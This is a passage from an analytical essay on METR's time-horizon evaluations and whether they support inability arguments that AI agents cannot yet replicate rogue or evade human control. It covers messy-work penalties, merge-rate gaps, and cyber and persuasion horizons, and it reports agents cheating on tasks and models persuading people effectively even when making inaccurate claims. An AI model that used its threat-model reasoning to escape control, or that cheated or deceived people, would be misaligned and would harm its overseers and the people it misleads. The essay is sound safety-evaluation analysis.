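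The inability argument therefore depends heavily on the premise that benchmarks overstate real ability. METR's evidence included agents that solved hour-long programming problems but made catastrophic errors in stocking a vending machine. This supports a generalization about ordinary work, but an inability argument requires the stronger claim that no workable route to the harm is easier for the agent than the test tasks it fails. Even if the average gap between benchmarks and real settings is large, one exception that leads to the harm defeats the argument. For example, an agent that runs a shop badly might still be good at breaking into servers.

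For rogue replication, METR also relied twice on the premise that agents do worse in real settings. It used the premise to treat 20 hours as an upper bound, and then again as a further reason to consider replication very unlikely. If agents do no worse in real settings along some route to replication, both the bound and the further reason fail.

The best defence of METR's argument is that it needs only a rough upper bound with a wide margin. METR chose a cautious value at nearly every step, and 20 hours is more than seven times the horizon it measured. Even with every successful cheat counted and the faulty tasks removed, the measured horizon was only 5 hours 15 minutes. Barnes had described a way to set a threshold without knowing where danger begins, which is to find the hardest test that a model would surely pass before becoming dangerous and treat a pass as the warning. If 20-hour tasks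 are such a test, METR has to be confident only that a model would pass them before becoming dangerous, and does not have to show that a model that fails them is helpless.

I think this defence succeeds for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, because no plausible error in the horizon would mean that an agent with so many ordinary failures could competently evade human control. It is less convincing for a hypothetical model at the 20-hour bound. Raising the bound makes it safer to predict that OpenAI will stay below it, but it also requires METR to show that a more capable model would be harmless. METR could calculate how far 2 hours 42 minutes was from 20 hours, but it had no way to calculate how far a model with a 20-hour horizon would be from successful rogue replication.

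### Ranking models and measuring distances

In August 2026, Lewis objected that scales of AI capability have uneven units, so they can show that one model is better than another but not by how much. Somebody who gets six questions right on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than somebody who gets four, but not 50 percent better. The objection applies to a wide margin because a margin is a distance on such a scale.

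Time horizons have this problem too, even though hours are real units. Lewis found that a model's horizon is nearly determined by the share of METR's tasks it passes, with each additional 6 percentage points corresponding to about one doubling. Going from 2 hours 42 minutes to 20 hours is a more than sevenfold increase, or 2.9 doublings, which corresponds to passing about 17 percentage points more of the tasks. 20 hours can therefore look remote or fairly close depending on the unit, and neither figure measures how much nearer the model would be to surviving on its own.

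Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 293 minutes after METR's March correction, and Claude Opus 4.6's was 719. If capability were proportional to hours, the step between these two versions would be a larger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, which would be an odd conclusion. Lewis suggests that the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty, in which case steady gains in ability would appear as exponential growth in hours.

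Evaluators hope to build a buffer between the capability a model needs for useful work and the capability at which it becomes dangerous. In the interview with Filan, Barnes illustrated this with a hypothetical ten-point scale. Suppose a model needs 5 points of capability to do a lot of useful research and 6 to carry out an elaborate scheme. If restrictions take away 2 points, the model would need 8 to scheme, which leaves a buffer of 3. This subtraction makes sense only if all the points are the same size.

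Lewis's objection does not refute METR's forecast. METR used past time horizons to predict future ones, and a regular trend is useful for that whatever the hours represent. Evaluators can also make some safety claims from rankings alone. If a new model is no more capable than models already in wide use without catastrophe, that is some reassurance about the new one. But this comparison doesn't cover the first model that is clearly better than all the others, and the older models may have been harmless because of how they behaved rather than what they could do. The objection most weakens the claim that a model is *far* below the dangerous level, which evaluators must support to show a margin of safety.

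### The forecast against later models

METR's forecast covered OpenAI's models until May 2026. In that period, METR added GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 to its chart. All three probably had time horizons below 16 hours, because METR first posted its notice about unreliable readings when it added Claude Mythos Preview. METR had no time horizon for GPT-5.5 at that point.

The closest check on the worst case is GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR reported on in late June. Subtracting the 60-day allowance suggests that OpenAI might have had a model this capable in late April, the month of the 13-hour-25-minute projection. METR's standard method gave GPT-5.6 Sol a central estimate of 11.3 hours, which is below that projection. The model might well have scored lower on the suite METR used for the forecast, since GPT-5 did. But the interval around the estimate extends well past 20 hours, and METR did not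 consider the figure robust. The available measurements therefore do not contradict the forecast, but they cannot confirm it.

According to OpenAI figures reported by Claw Times, GPT-5.4 scored 68.5 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 73.1 percent on internal coding tasks with a median estimated human time of 20 hours. About half of those tasks are shorter than 20 hours, and OpenAI estimated the human times, so the scores do not directly refute METR's prediction. But if the slope from METR's suite applied and the task lengths were spread evenly around the median, GPT-5.4's horizon on OpenAI's tasks would be about 50 hours, so a 20-hour bound on one collection of software tasks may not hold for another.

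METR based the forecast on the growth of OpenAI's models and drew no conclusion about other developers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 already had a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, three months into the period. METR's first estimate for the model, 14.5 hours, was above the worst case it had projected for OpenAI in April. By May, no one could have used METR's suite to confirm that the 20-hour bound still held for AI in general.

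Even for OpenAI, the bound was unlikely to last a year. *METR Time Horizons* put growth after the January 2026 update at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, though it predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. At tenfold a year, the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, so a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in November 2025 would reach 20 hours around the start of October 2026.

By June, METR was already relying on different evidence to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. Other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. In November 2025, METR had used a measured horizon to check whether a model was on the trend. This time it did not trust the measured horizon and used the trend to make up for it, so it depended more on OpenAI's benchmark scores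 to detect a sudden jump in ability.

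## How far does performance fall on messier work?

METR's inability argument depends on agents being worse at real work than at test tasks. METR has measured parts of this gap by comparing cleaner and messier tasks within the suite, and by asking people to judge code that automated scoring had marked correct. Performance drops a lot in both comparisons, but the size of the drop varies with the model, the task and the standard of judgement.

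### Sixteen features of messy work

Kwa and colleagues chose their 16 features of messy work because they expected them to be commoner in real work than in test tasks, and to cause trouble for AI agents. Two contractors and a researcher marked each feature as present or absent in every task. A task scores one point for each of these statements that is true of it:

- It comes from a real problem or represents a complete real job, and nobody has simplified it.
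- It uses up a limited resource, such as a fixed number of guesses.
- The agent can't easily return everything to its starting state.
- A weaker professional would be fairly likely to make an irreversible mistake in the first half of the work.
- The surroundings change even if the agent does nothing.
- It is hard to tell whether the agent's own actions caused an effect.
- A person has to do some of the scoring.
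- The result has to serve its evident purpose as well as meet the stated conditions.
- The instructions leave out something about the scoring that affects what the agent should do.
- An opponent exploits the agent's weaknesses.
- The agent has no ready-made way to check its answer.
- It requires coordination in real time, with others or among several processes.
- The agent has to modify itself or build itself a new tool.
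- The agent has to improve its own performance across a wide range of tasks.
- The agent has to find out things it could not have known beforehand.
- An unusual constraint or property makes it much harder than a routine version.

The average score was 3.2, compared with 9 to 15 for writing a good research paper.

Longer tasks tend to be messier, so Kwa and colleagues compared each HCAST task's success rate with the rate its length would predict. Each additional messiness feature lowered success by about 8 percentage points. Messiness accounted for a quarter of the variation in success that length didn't explain.

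This effect is large in terms of time horizons. A fall from 50 to 42 percent reduces the log-odds of success by 0.33. On GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's curve, the log-odds fall by 0.57 each time task length doubles, so each feature has the same effect as making the task about 1.5 times as long, which shortens the horizon by roughly a third. Rogue replication has at least a dozen of the features, almost nine more than the average task. If each had the same effect, a 20-hour horizon on METR's suite would shrink to about 36 minutes for rogue replication.

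That figure is too unreliable to be reassuring, because it extends a straight-line estimate well beyond the messiest task in the data. It also assumes that all features matter equally, for example that a limit on guesses hurts an agent as much as a human opponent does. Very few tasks in the suite involve opponents, so the average effect of a feature is weak evidence of how much an opponent matters. Kwa and colleagues chose features that seemed hard for the models of the time, and warned that adjustments for messiness might work less well for much later models.

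Messiness can hurt people more than agents. In one HCAST task, the agent has to find a fact in a collection of local documents. Kwa and colleagues made a messier version by replacing the folder names with random numbers, giving the files meaningless names and no longer saying which report held the answer. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34 percent to 50 percent. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact name in the question, "AR report", found nothing because the document used a slightly different name, and guessed. Without a name to search for, it looked more widely and found the document more often.

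### Two halves with the same trend

Kwa and colleagues also split the tasks into a messier and a cleaner half. On tasks under an hour, agents' success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025. Agents did worse on the messier tasks throughout, but improved about as fast on them, with no sign of a plateau.

Moderate messiness delayed agents' progress but didn't stop it. Agents gained 40 points in 28 months, or about 1.4 points a month. At that rate, they would take roughly six months to make up the 8-point penalty for one extra messiness feature.

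These parallel trends provide very little evidence about very messy work, because even the messier half contains no task with more than eight features. If agents hit a barrier at ten features, perhaps because they cannot run a hidden operation for months without feedback, both halves of the suite would be below it and the trends would look the same. The data are not evidence for such a barrier, but they can't rule it out. An inability argument would be stronger if progress had been slower on messier tasks, but it was not clearly slower in the only range measured.

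### Code that passes tests but not review

Researchers can remove the limits of automatic scoring by having people read the agent's work, which is called holistic scoring. METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) did this with 18 jobs from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. Each job had taken the project's own developers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a basic scaffold, got a working copy of the project and the description of the job, but not the original developer's tests.

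The agent's code passed all of those tests in 38 percent of attempts, with a margin of error of 19 points. This is close to the rate expected, based on METR's suite, for a model with a horizon of about an hour. METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions and judged that none could go into the project without further work. Only four of these had passed the tests, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor or missing documentation, three broke the project's formatting rules, and one got the main function wrong. The submissions that had failed the tests had similar faults at similar rates, except for errors in the main function.

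One job was to write a function that applies an operation to every item in a list. The agent's function worked and matched the human version apart from two small differences. METR still counted the job as unfinished because the tests, documentation and formatting were inadequate, and estimated that a person would need 30 minutes to fix them. The average estimate for submissions that passed the tests was 26 minutes, about a third of the time a developer had taken to do the whole job. The score of zero out of 15 therefore understates how useful the agent was. The two projects also have hundreds of contributors and much stricter standards than most software.

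METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) tested the same gap on a larger scale, using the benchmark of real open-source repairs that Kwa and colleagues had used to check their trend. Developers submit changes to open-source projects as pull requests, which the projects' maintainers either merge or send back for corrections. METR had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written pull requests without telling them who or what had written each one.

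Maintainers can disagree about good code, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68 percent. After adjusting for that rate, METR found that the AI models' merge rate was 24 percentage points below their test score. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the models' changes that passed the tests.

METR converted both scores into time horizons, using the benchmark's own estimates of task length:

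| Model | Horizon by automatic tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min | 5 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 35 min | 4 min | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min | 20 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50 min | 8 min | 6 |

The ratios are rough because they come from rounded figures and because METR had to extrapolate, as most tasks in the benchmark are of similar length. METR was confident that the tests greatly overstated the horizons but not that the gap was growing. Merge rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR counted only models that were the best available at release. In one of the three projects, merge rates rose faster than test scores. *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a commentary on the same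 data, questions whether merge rates have been rising at all.

For the threat models, the reasons for rejection matter more than the number of rejections. Some changes passed the tests but did not solve the problem or broke other parts of the program, and such failures would hurt a rogue agent too. Other changes were merely wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which would matter much less to an agent that nobody supervises. Claude 4 Opus had nearly the same merge rate as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were only about code quality, whereas the older model had more often failed the tests. Claude 4 Opus would therefore be a more capable rogue agent, even though a developer would see almost no progress in the merge rate.

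Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works. This was rare in METR's study. Maintainers reviewed some changes that had failed the tests for 27 problems and found a valid solution to only one.

METR gave the agents one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. METR thought better prompting could solve many of the remaining problems, and it did not conclude that agents are unable to write code fit to merge.

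### Maintainers, contractors and prior context

Time horizons also depend on whose working time METR uses. Kwa and colleagues compared the professional contractors who normally provide those times with the maintainers of one of METR's own code repositories. On four jobs from that repository, the maintainers were between 5 and 18 times faster. Three of the jobs took maintainers 5 minutes each and took contractors 81, 69 and 93 minutes. The fourth took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113 minutes, and the contractor's solution still needed changes before anyone could merge it.

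Most of this difference comes from prior context. A maintainer already knows how the program is organized, which tools it uses and what its users want. The contractors were skilled, but they had to look up unfamiliar tools and remind themselves of statistical methods. METR therefore acknowledges that its human times probably overestimate how long an expert would need in their own job.

The AI agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. One job, writing simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor an hour and a half. Agents failed it in all of about 30 attempts, which would be surprising for a five-minute task but not for a 90-minute one. Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents and contractors struggled for different reasons. The agents knew the tools and techniques but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase.

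Judging by the four jobs, dividing a long time horizon by 5 or 18 would probably give too low a figure for experienced staff. The contractors' extra time was 76, 64, 88 and 93 minutes, which looks more like a fixed time for getting started than a multiplier. An extra hour and a half makes a five-minute job take 19 times as long but adds only 7.5% to a 20-hour one. Larger jobs probably require more background knowledge, so the extra time won't stay fixed, but the ratio of contractor time to staff time should still fall as jobs get longer. Another reason not to apply these ratios is that METR designs its test tasks to require little context, unlike the repository jobs.

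Whether maintainers or contractors are the right comparison also depends on the threat. Automated AI research would have to replace people who have worked on a project for months, so maintainers' times are more relevant. An AI system breaking into an unfamiliar company's computers would lack context, so contractors' times would be a fairer guide to the difficulty. A developer's own agent falls between the two, because the developer can give it the project's history and notes.

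### Witkin's critique and the replies

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that these and other flaws make the time-horizon chart worthless. He first criticizes the tasks as unrealistic. No model had a success rate above 30 percent on the messier half of the study's tasks. Witkin thinks METR should have made that its headline result, because those tasks are the closest to real work.

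Witkin mainly criticizes the human times. METR used 286 successful attempts on 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task, and recruited the workers mainly through its employees' professional networks. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, but only the fastest person on each task got the bonus for speed. Witkin argues that most of them would therefore have earned more by working slowly. He also identifies 35 of the study's 46 HCAST task families and finds that 11 of them have published solutions, which models may have memorized.

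Hourly pay is a weakness, but its effect is less clear than Witkin suggests. METR asked the workers to finish as quickly as possible. Kwa and colleagues also found that their payment scheme encouraged people to guess or give up early and move on to a task on which they expected to earn more. METR counts only successful attempts. Slow workers therefore make a task look longer, but it looks shorter if the people who would have needed the longest give up. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon of only about an hour and a half for the workers themselves, although METR would pay for up to eight hours on a task. They thought this figure was artificially low and attributed many of the failures to the incentives.

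Several readers argued that the trend holds even if the individual horizons are wrong. If every human time is three times too long, every horizon is too, and the doubling time stays the same. Witkin replies that the errors are probably uneven. Specialists might speed up long tasks far more than short ones, in which case the true horizons would have grown more slowly. This worry is reasonable, but in the repository comparison the contractors' times were proportionally most inflated on the shortest tasks, and correcting for that would make growth look faster.

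Thomas Kwa, writing for METR in January 2026, answered critics of the study more generally. He accepted that top engineers would be faster than the people METR had timed, that many tasks had few timings or none, and that other reasonable conventions could change the horizons by more than 25 percent. METR had published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but Kwa had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

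Kwa still stood by the long-run trend of time horizons doubling every six to seven months. The tasks' lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so even an error that grows with task length would barely change that trend. A colleague, Tom Cunningham, had pointed out the more serious problem that most of the longest tasks have no human timings. A systematic error in METR's estimates for them could distort the measured speedup in 2025. Those tasks also matter most for a 20-hour threshold.

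Witkin's critique weakens precise claims, such as that a certain model's time horizon is below 20 hours, much more than it weakens the evidence that newer models are improving. In the comments on Transformer, which published the essay, one reader objected that the chart clearly contains some signal and that the useful question is how far to change one's views. The reply that they shouldn't change at all is too strong. The same agents attempted the same tasks, and biased estimates of how long those tasks take humans cannot explain why newer models complete many more of them.

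### Which errors are safe

Witkin was arguing against people who use the chart to predict rapid automation. Inflated horizons are a serious problem for those predictions, but they make an inability argument more cautious. If a model with a measured horizon of ten hours really has a horizon of two hours, it is further from danger than the evaluator thinks. Errors that hide capability are the dangerous ones here because they could lead the evaluator to declare a dangerous model safe.

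| Feature of the measurement | Effect on the horizon | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic scoring | Raises it | Tests pass code that maintainers would reject |
| Clean tasks | Raises it | Agents usually do worse as messiness increases |
| Workers without prior context | Raises it | Tasks look longer than they are for experienced staff |
| Published tasks and solutions | Raises it | Models may have memorized answers |
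| Hourly pay | Unclear | It rewards slow work, but the scheme also encouraged people to give up |
| Leaving out failed human attempts | Lowers it | Hard tasks look shorter than they are |
| Geometric mean of human times | Lowers it | An ordinary average would be about 25 percent higher |
| Pass marks from people using AI tools (RE-Bench) | Lowers it | Agents have to beat a higher score |
| Basic scaffolds and limited computing | Lowers it | Agents could do better with more help |
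| Overly strict tests | Lowers it | Working solutions count as failures |

The largest measured errors are in the upper half of the table. Maintainers' decisions cut some horizons to a fifth or less, whereas the choice of average changes them by about a quarter. The effect of limited help could be large, but nobody has measured it nearly as well. In the original study, Kwa and colleagues spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time improving the setup for each of two models and made at most minor changes for the others. More than 80 percent of successful attempts cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged. A developer or a thief could therefore spend far more on each task and still pay less than they would for human labor.

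Inflated horizons also provide a safety margin only if the evaluator sets the danger threshold without relying on inflated horizons. METR judged 20 hours to be safe partly from how earlier agents with known horizons behaved in practice, and those horizons were inflated too. If agents with a measured horizon of two hours really had one of 20 minutes, and METR used their failures to judge what a measured horizon means, it has already allowed for the inflation, so subtracting it again would count it twice.

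### A stable discount or a temporary lag?

If the messiness gap were reliable, an evaluator might apply a standard discount, for example treating a 20-hour horizon on the suite as a three-hour horizon on real work. The parallel trends up to 2025 offer some support for this. Developers also train models on automatically gradable tasks, which should keep scores on such tasks ahead of performance on real work. Kwa argued that benchmark makers could avoid overestimating real performance only by building gradable tasks that are more realistic than the AI companies' own, which is hard.

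Other evidence suggests that developers could close much of the gap quickly. Most of the faults METR found in 2025, such as missing documentation, were easy to fix individually. Agents were already making partial progress on these softer requirements, and METR suggested that if AI models could grade such work well, developers could train agents on it as they do on code with tests. Agents can also do much better when people guide them. The research group Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes merged into the public repository of OpenAI's Codex between April 2025 and June 2026. It had three AI models estimate how long each change would take an experienced engineer without AI. On a small but growing share of working days, the changes a contributor merged were estimated to take over 24 hours in total. The estimates come from AI models and the contributors were people using AI, so this doesn't show that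 agents can close the gap alone.

The two views are less opposed than they look, because a stable discount is also a fixed delay. METR put the overstatement for Claude 4.5 Sonnet at roughly sevenfold, or 2.8 doublings. If horizons on messy work grow as fast as those on clean tasks, they reach any given level about 20 months later at the long-run doubling time of seven months, or about ten months later at a doubling time of 3.6 months. If clean horizons doubled every 3.6 months and messy ones only every seven, the gap would triple in a year, and the discount would become more reassuring over time. The merge data are too noisy to show whether the gap is widening.

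They are also a reason not to use one discount for every model. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet had similar horizons when judged by automatic tests, 39 and 50 minutes, but horizons of 2 and 8 minutes when judged by maintainers. Even allowing for the noise in these estimates, a developer could improve a model's work on messy tasks severalfold with little change in its test score. An evaluator who applied an older model's discount to the new score would miss nearly all of that improvement. To rely on a discount, the evaluator would have to measure it again for each new model, on tasks that resemble those in the threat model.

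## Do software scores carry over to the other skills these threats need?

Agents score lower on messier software tasks, but the threats also require skills outside software. A rogue system might have to break into computers, use websites designed for people, persuade someone to help it and predict what an investigator will do next. An evaluator who infers from a software time horizon that a model can't do these things assumes that the model is no better at them than at software.

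### Time horizons in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the measure to nine existing benchmarks, covering subjects including science questions, competition mathematics, programming, computer use, video and self-driving cars. Most published results give only a model's overall percentage, which isn't enough to fit both a horizon and a slope. In those cases METR assumed the average slope from its own suite, about 0.6, and found the horizon that would produce the observed percentage. When METR tested this shortcut on its own suite, the horizons were usually within 25 percent of the original estimates and always within a factor of two.

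OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks done by looking at the screen, shows how the shortcut works. According to *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, people took a median of about 112 seconds on its tasks, and the best AI systems of 2025 completed a little over 40 percent. A success rate of 40 percent means log-odds of −0.41, and dividing by 0.6 gives −0.68 doublings. If every task took exactly 112 seconds, the horizon would be 0.68 doublings below that, at about 70 seconds.

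In science, mathematics and programming, the best models of early 2025 had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, and horizons were doubling every two to six months. METR's software figure was in the middle of this group. On visual computer use, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, though they were growing about as fast. At one doubling every four months, that gap is roughly two years of progress. The OSWorld paper had traced 75 percent of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, but agents also did badly on WebArena, where they could read a web page's structure as text. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. Physical work can be even further behind. In January 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

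Many of the study's figures for how long tasks take humans were rough. Those for one mathematics benchmark came from Kwa working through sample questions. METR also warned that it had looked mostly at fields where AI does well, so its benchmarks may understate how much horizons vary between fields.

A time horizon has no useful meaning for some skills. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82 percent of questions about videos under two minutes and 67 percent about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline to 50 percent would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, mostly because a question about a long video may take no more steps to answer than one about a short video. METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for most models, doubling the task length raised the odds of failure by less than 28 percent.

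Several skills in the threat models probably fail this test too. Persuading a stranger to do a small favour and persuading a security guard to do a large one might each take 15 minutes, but the second is far harder.

### Breaking into computers

Offensive cybersecurity is closer to METR's suite than most of the other skills are, and researchers have measured time horizons for it directly. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) reported a 50 percent horizon of six minutes for the best models of mid-2025, based on five benchmarks, with a doubling time of about five months. OpenAI's o3 had a software horizon of 110 minutes around the same time. In a discussion of *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, Peters agreed that much of this gap could come from one benchmark's human times, which were used to anchor other estimates but weren't comparable with ordinary completion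 times.

A 2026 study by Lyptus Research, which drew on ten professional security experts, found a much smaller gap. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex had 50 percent horizons of about three hours when limited to two million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) per task. METR's software horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours.

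By May 2026, another cyber suite, run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), had become too easy to measure the newest models fully. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses the 80 percent horizon and caps each task at 2.5 million tokens. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, rated at 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt. Without the cap, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

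AISI calculated that METR's 80 percent software horizon had doubled every 4.2 months over a similar period, so software scores have been a fair guide to how fast hacking skill grows. They have been a worse guide to its level, because the measured gap shrank from about eighteenfold in mid-2025 to fourfold in early 2026. Differences in method account for some of that change, but an evaluator who applied the 2025 ratio to the 2026 models would have badly underestimated them. None of these results covers the whole skill. AISI's tasks are self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses, and AISI cautions that they don't show how models would do against defended systems.

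### Judgement and opponents

Dealing with defenders is among agents' weakest skills. METR's *Progress Report* (June 2026) describes agents completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress is easy to check. Its examples are finding security flaws, making programs faster and rebuilding existing software, as in the MirrorCode benchmark. Agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling adversaries. METR drew on six benchmarks, information from four AI companies about how they used agents, and eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight.

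This may be partly because developers train models on tasks that a program can easily score, and nobody has a similarly easy way to score whether a plan would have fooled an experienced investigator.

This weakness is evidence that agents can't carry out rogue replication, which requires all three skills. But METR reported it as an overall judgement, without a scale comparable to the time horizon, so evaluators can't track how fast agents are improving at stealth as they can for software.

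### A skill where models are ahead

METR's present suite doesn't test persuasion, and here the software score errs in the other direction. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run at AISI and the University of Oxford with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a human. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

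The toughest human opponents were 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a £1,000 prize. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points further than an unrelated chat did, and the AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters. Eight hours of coaching, in which the debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, did not significantly improve their results.

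In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years, increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with an unrelated chat, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. The model's 12-hour software time horizon, as measured by METR, doesn't indicate how well it can persuade people to donate.

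The AI models' advantage came mainly from how much information they supplied. They wrote almost 300 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to the debaters' length and speed, the models only tied with the coached debaters. A rogue agent posing as a person would have to stay within roughly those limits, but it would still be as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, and it could hold many conversations at once. It would also lose little persuasiveness by lying, because inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with changes of opinion as accurate ones.

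The AI models' effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and Hackenburg and colleagues detected no effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. This fading matters a great deal for elections but less for an agent that needs somebody to open an account the same day. A more serious limit is that the participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, with at most £1 at stake.

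### One factor behind many scores

Despite these differences, models that do better on one benchmark usually do better on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and only slightly lower, at 0.68, for benchmarks in different categories. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

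Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index on this pattern. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which gives each model *m* a capability *C* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

The curve has the same shape as METR's, but the difficulties are estimated from the models' own scores instead of human working times. The resulting capability figure, *C*, explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62 percent for single benchmarks. The fitted line gives a horizon of exp(3.69*C* − 4.58) minutes. For OpenAI's o3, which has a capability of 2.51, that is 108 minutes, compared with the 110 METR measured.

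This is good evidence that a time horizon reflects more than skill at METR's particular tasks. If a new model has a much longer horizon than its predecessors, evaluators should expect it to be better at most other tasks too, including ones they haven't tested.

However, the wide range of model ages probably inflates the correlations. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at nearly everything, so scores on almost any two benchmarks rise together. Epoch AI notes that scores might correlate less among models of similar age. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the main factor's share of the variation on four benchmarks fell from 92 percent to 64 percent once developers began releasing models trained to reason at length. The second figure is based on only four models, so it is weak evidence of a real change.

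Developers' choices also affect which skills a model is good at. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for patterns that the main factor doesn't explain and found a borderline one: some models were unusually good at agentic tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that fitted it best were all versions of Claude. The essay contrasts two explanations for the main factor. One underlying ability might improve everything, or developers might happen to work on many unrelated abilities at the same time. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but the difference matters for safety. If developers have to work on each ability separately, a skill could stay weak for years while nobody trains it, then improve abruptly once somebody does.

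Even a perfect correlation between software scores and another skill wouldn't put an upper limit on that skill. If every model's horizon for computer use were exactly one-fiftieth of its software horizon, the two would rank all models identically, but using the software figure for computer use would overstate the horizon by a factor of 50. For a skill in which models are ahead of people, the same mistake would understate their ability and make a dangerous model look safe.

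The correlations are far from perfect. If scores follow a normal distribution, a rank correlation of 0.68 means that, of two models, the one that does better on one benchmark also does better on the other about three times in four. That helps in guessing which model deserves more testing, but an inability argument has to cover the exceptions. Epoch AI cautions that highly specialized models may receive low index scores even if they are very capable in their own field. The index's usual data contain almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* added 34 of them to produce a separate cyber score.

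Measuring tasks by how long they take people introduces a further difficulty, because models have different strengths and weaknesses from people. A person who can finish a 20-hour software project can almost certainly fill in a web form and notice that a colleague is suspicious, but an AI model with a 20-hour horizon may be unable to do either, or may do one of them better than any human. Most people score almost perfectly on the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while many models do the opposite. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) therefore replaced the single scale with four, for abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests, and predicted held-out scores much better than a one-scale version did.

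### When the weakest skill sets the limit

If skills are this uneven, an evaluator might base a threat assessment on the agent's weakest skill. METR suggested in its cross-domain study that when AI automates research or the wider economy will probably depend on progress in the last skills to be automated. The same reasoning applies to a threat that requires many skills, because an agent that is hopeless at one of them will fail however good it is at the others.

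Test designers call such skills non-compensatory. In a compensatory test, strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. The four-axis index assumes that skills are compensatory, and a non-compensatory version of it failed to converge. That failure is hardly evidence about the threats, because the index had scores for only 6 percent of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, but the available data don't support the weakest-link view either.

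Outside tests, what matters is whether the agent can meet a need in some other way. If it has to commit to one method for each need, its chance of overall success has an upper limit:

$$P(\text{success}) \le \min_i \, \max_j \, p_{ij}$$

Here *p* is the chance that method *j* meets need *i*. If the agent uses the best available method for each need, the need it is least likely to meet sets the limit. A weak skill therefore matters only if the agent can't get around it by hiring, persuading, buying or coding.

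To see the difference, suppose the owner of a registered company gives an agent £2,000 and asks it to sell illustrated notebooks online at a profit. The owner deals with the bank and the tax office. The percentages below are invented.

| Need | By the agent's own skill | Way around | With the way around |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build and maintain the website | 95% | None needed | 95% |
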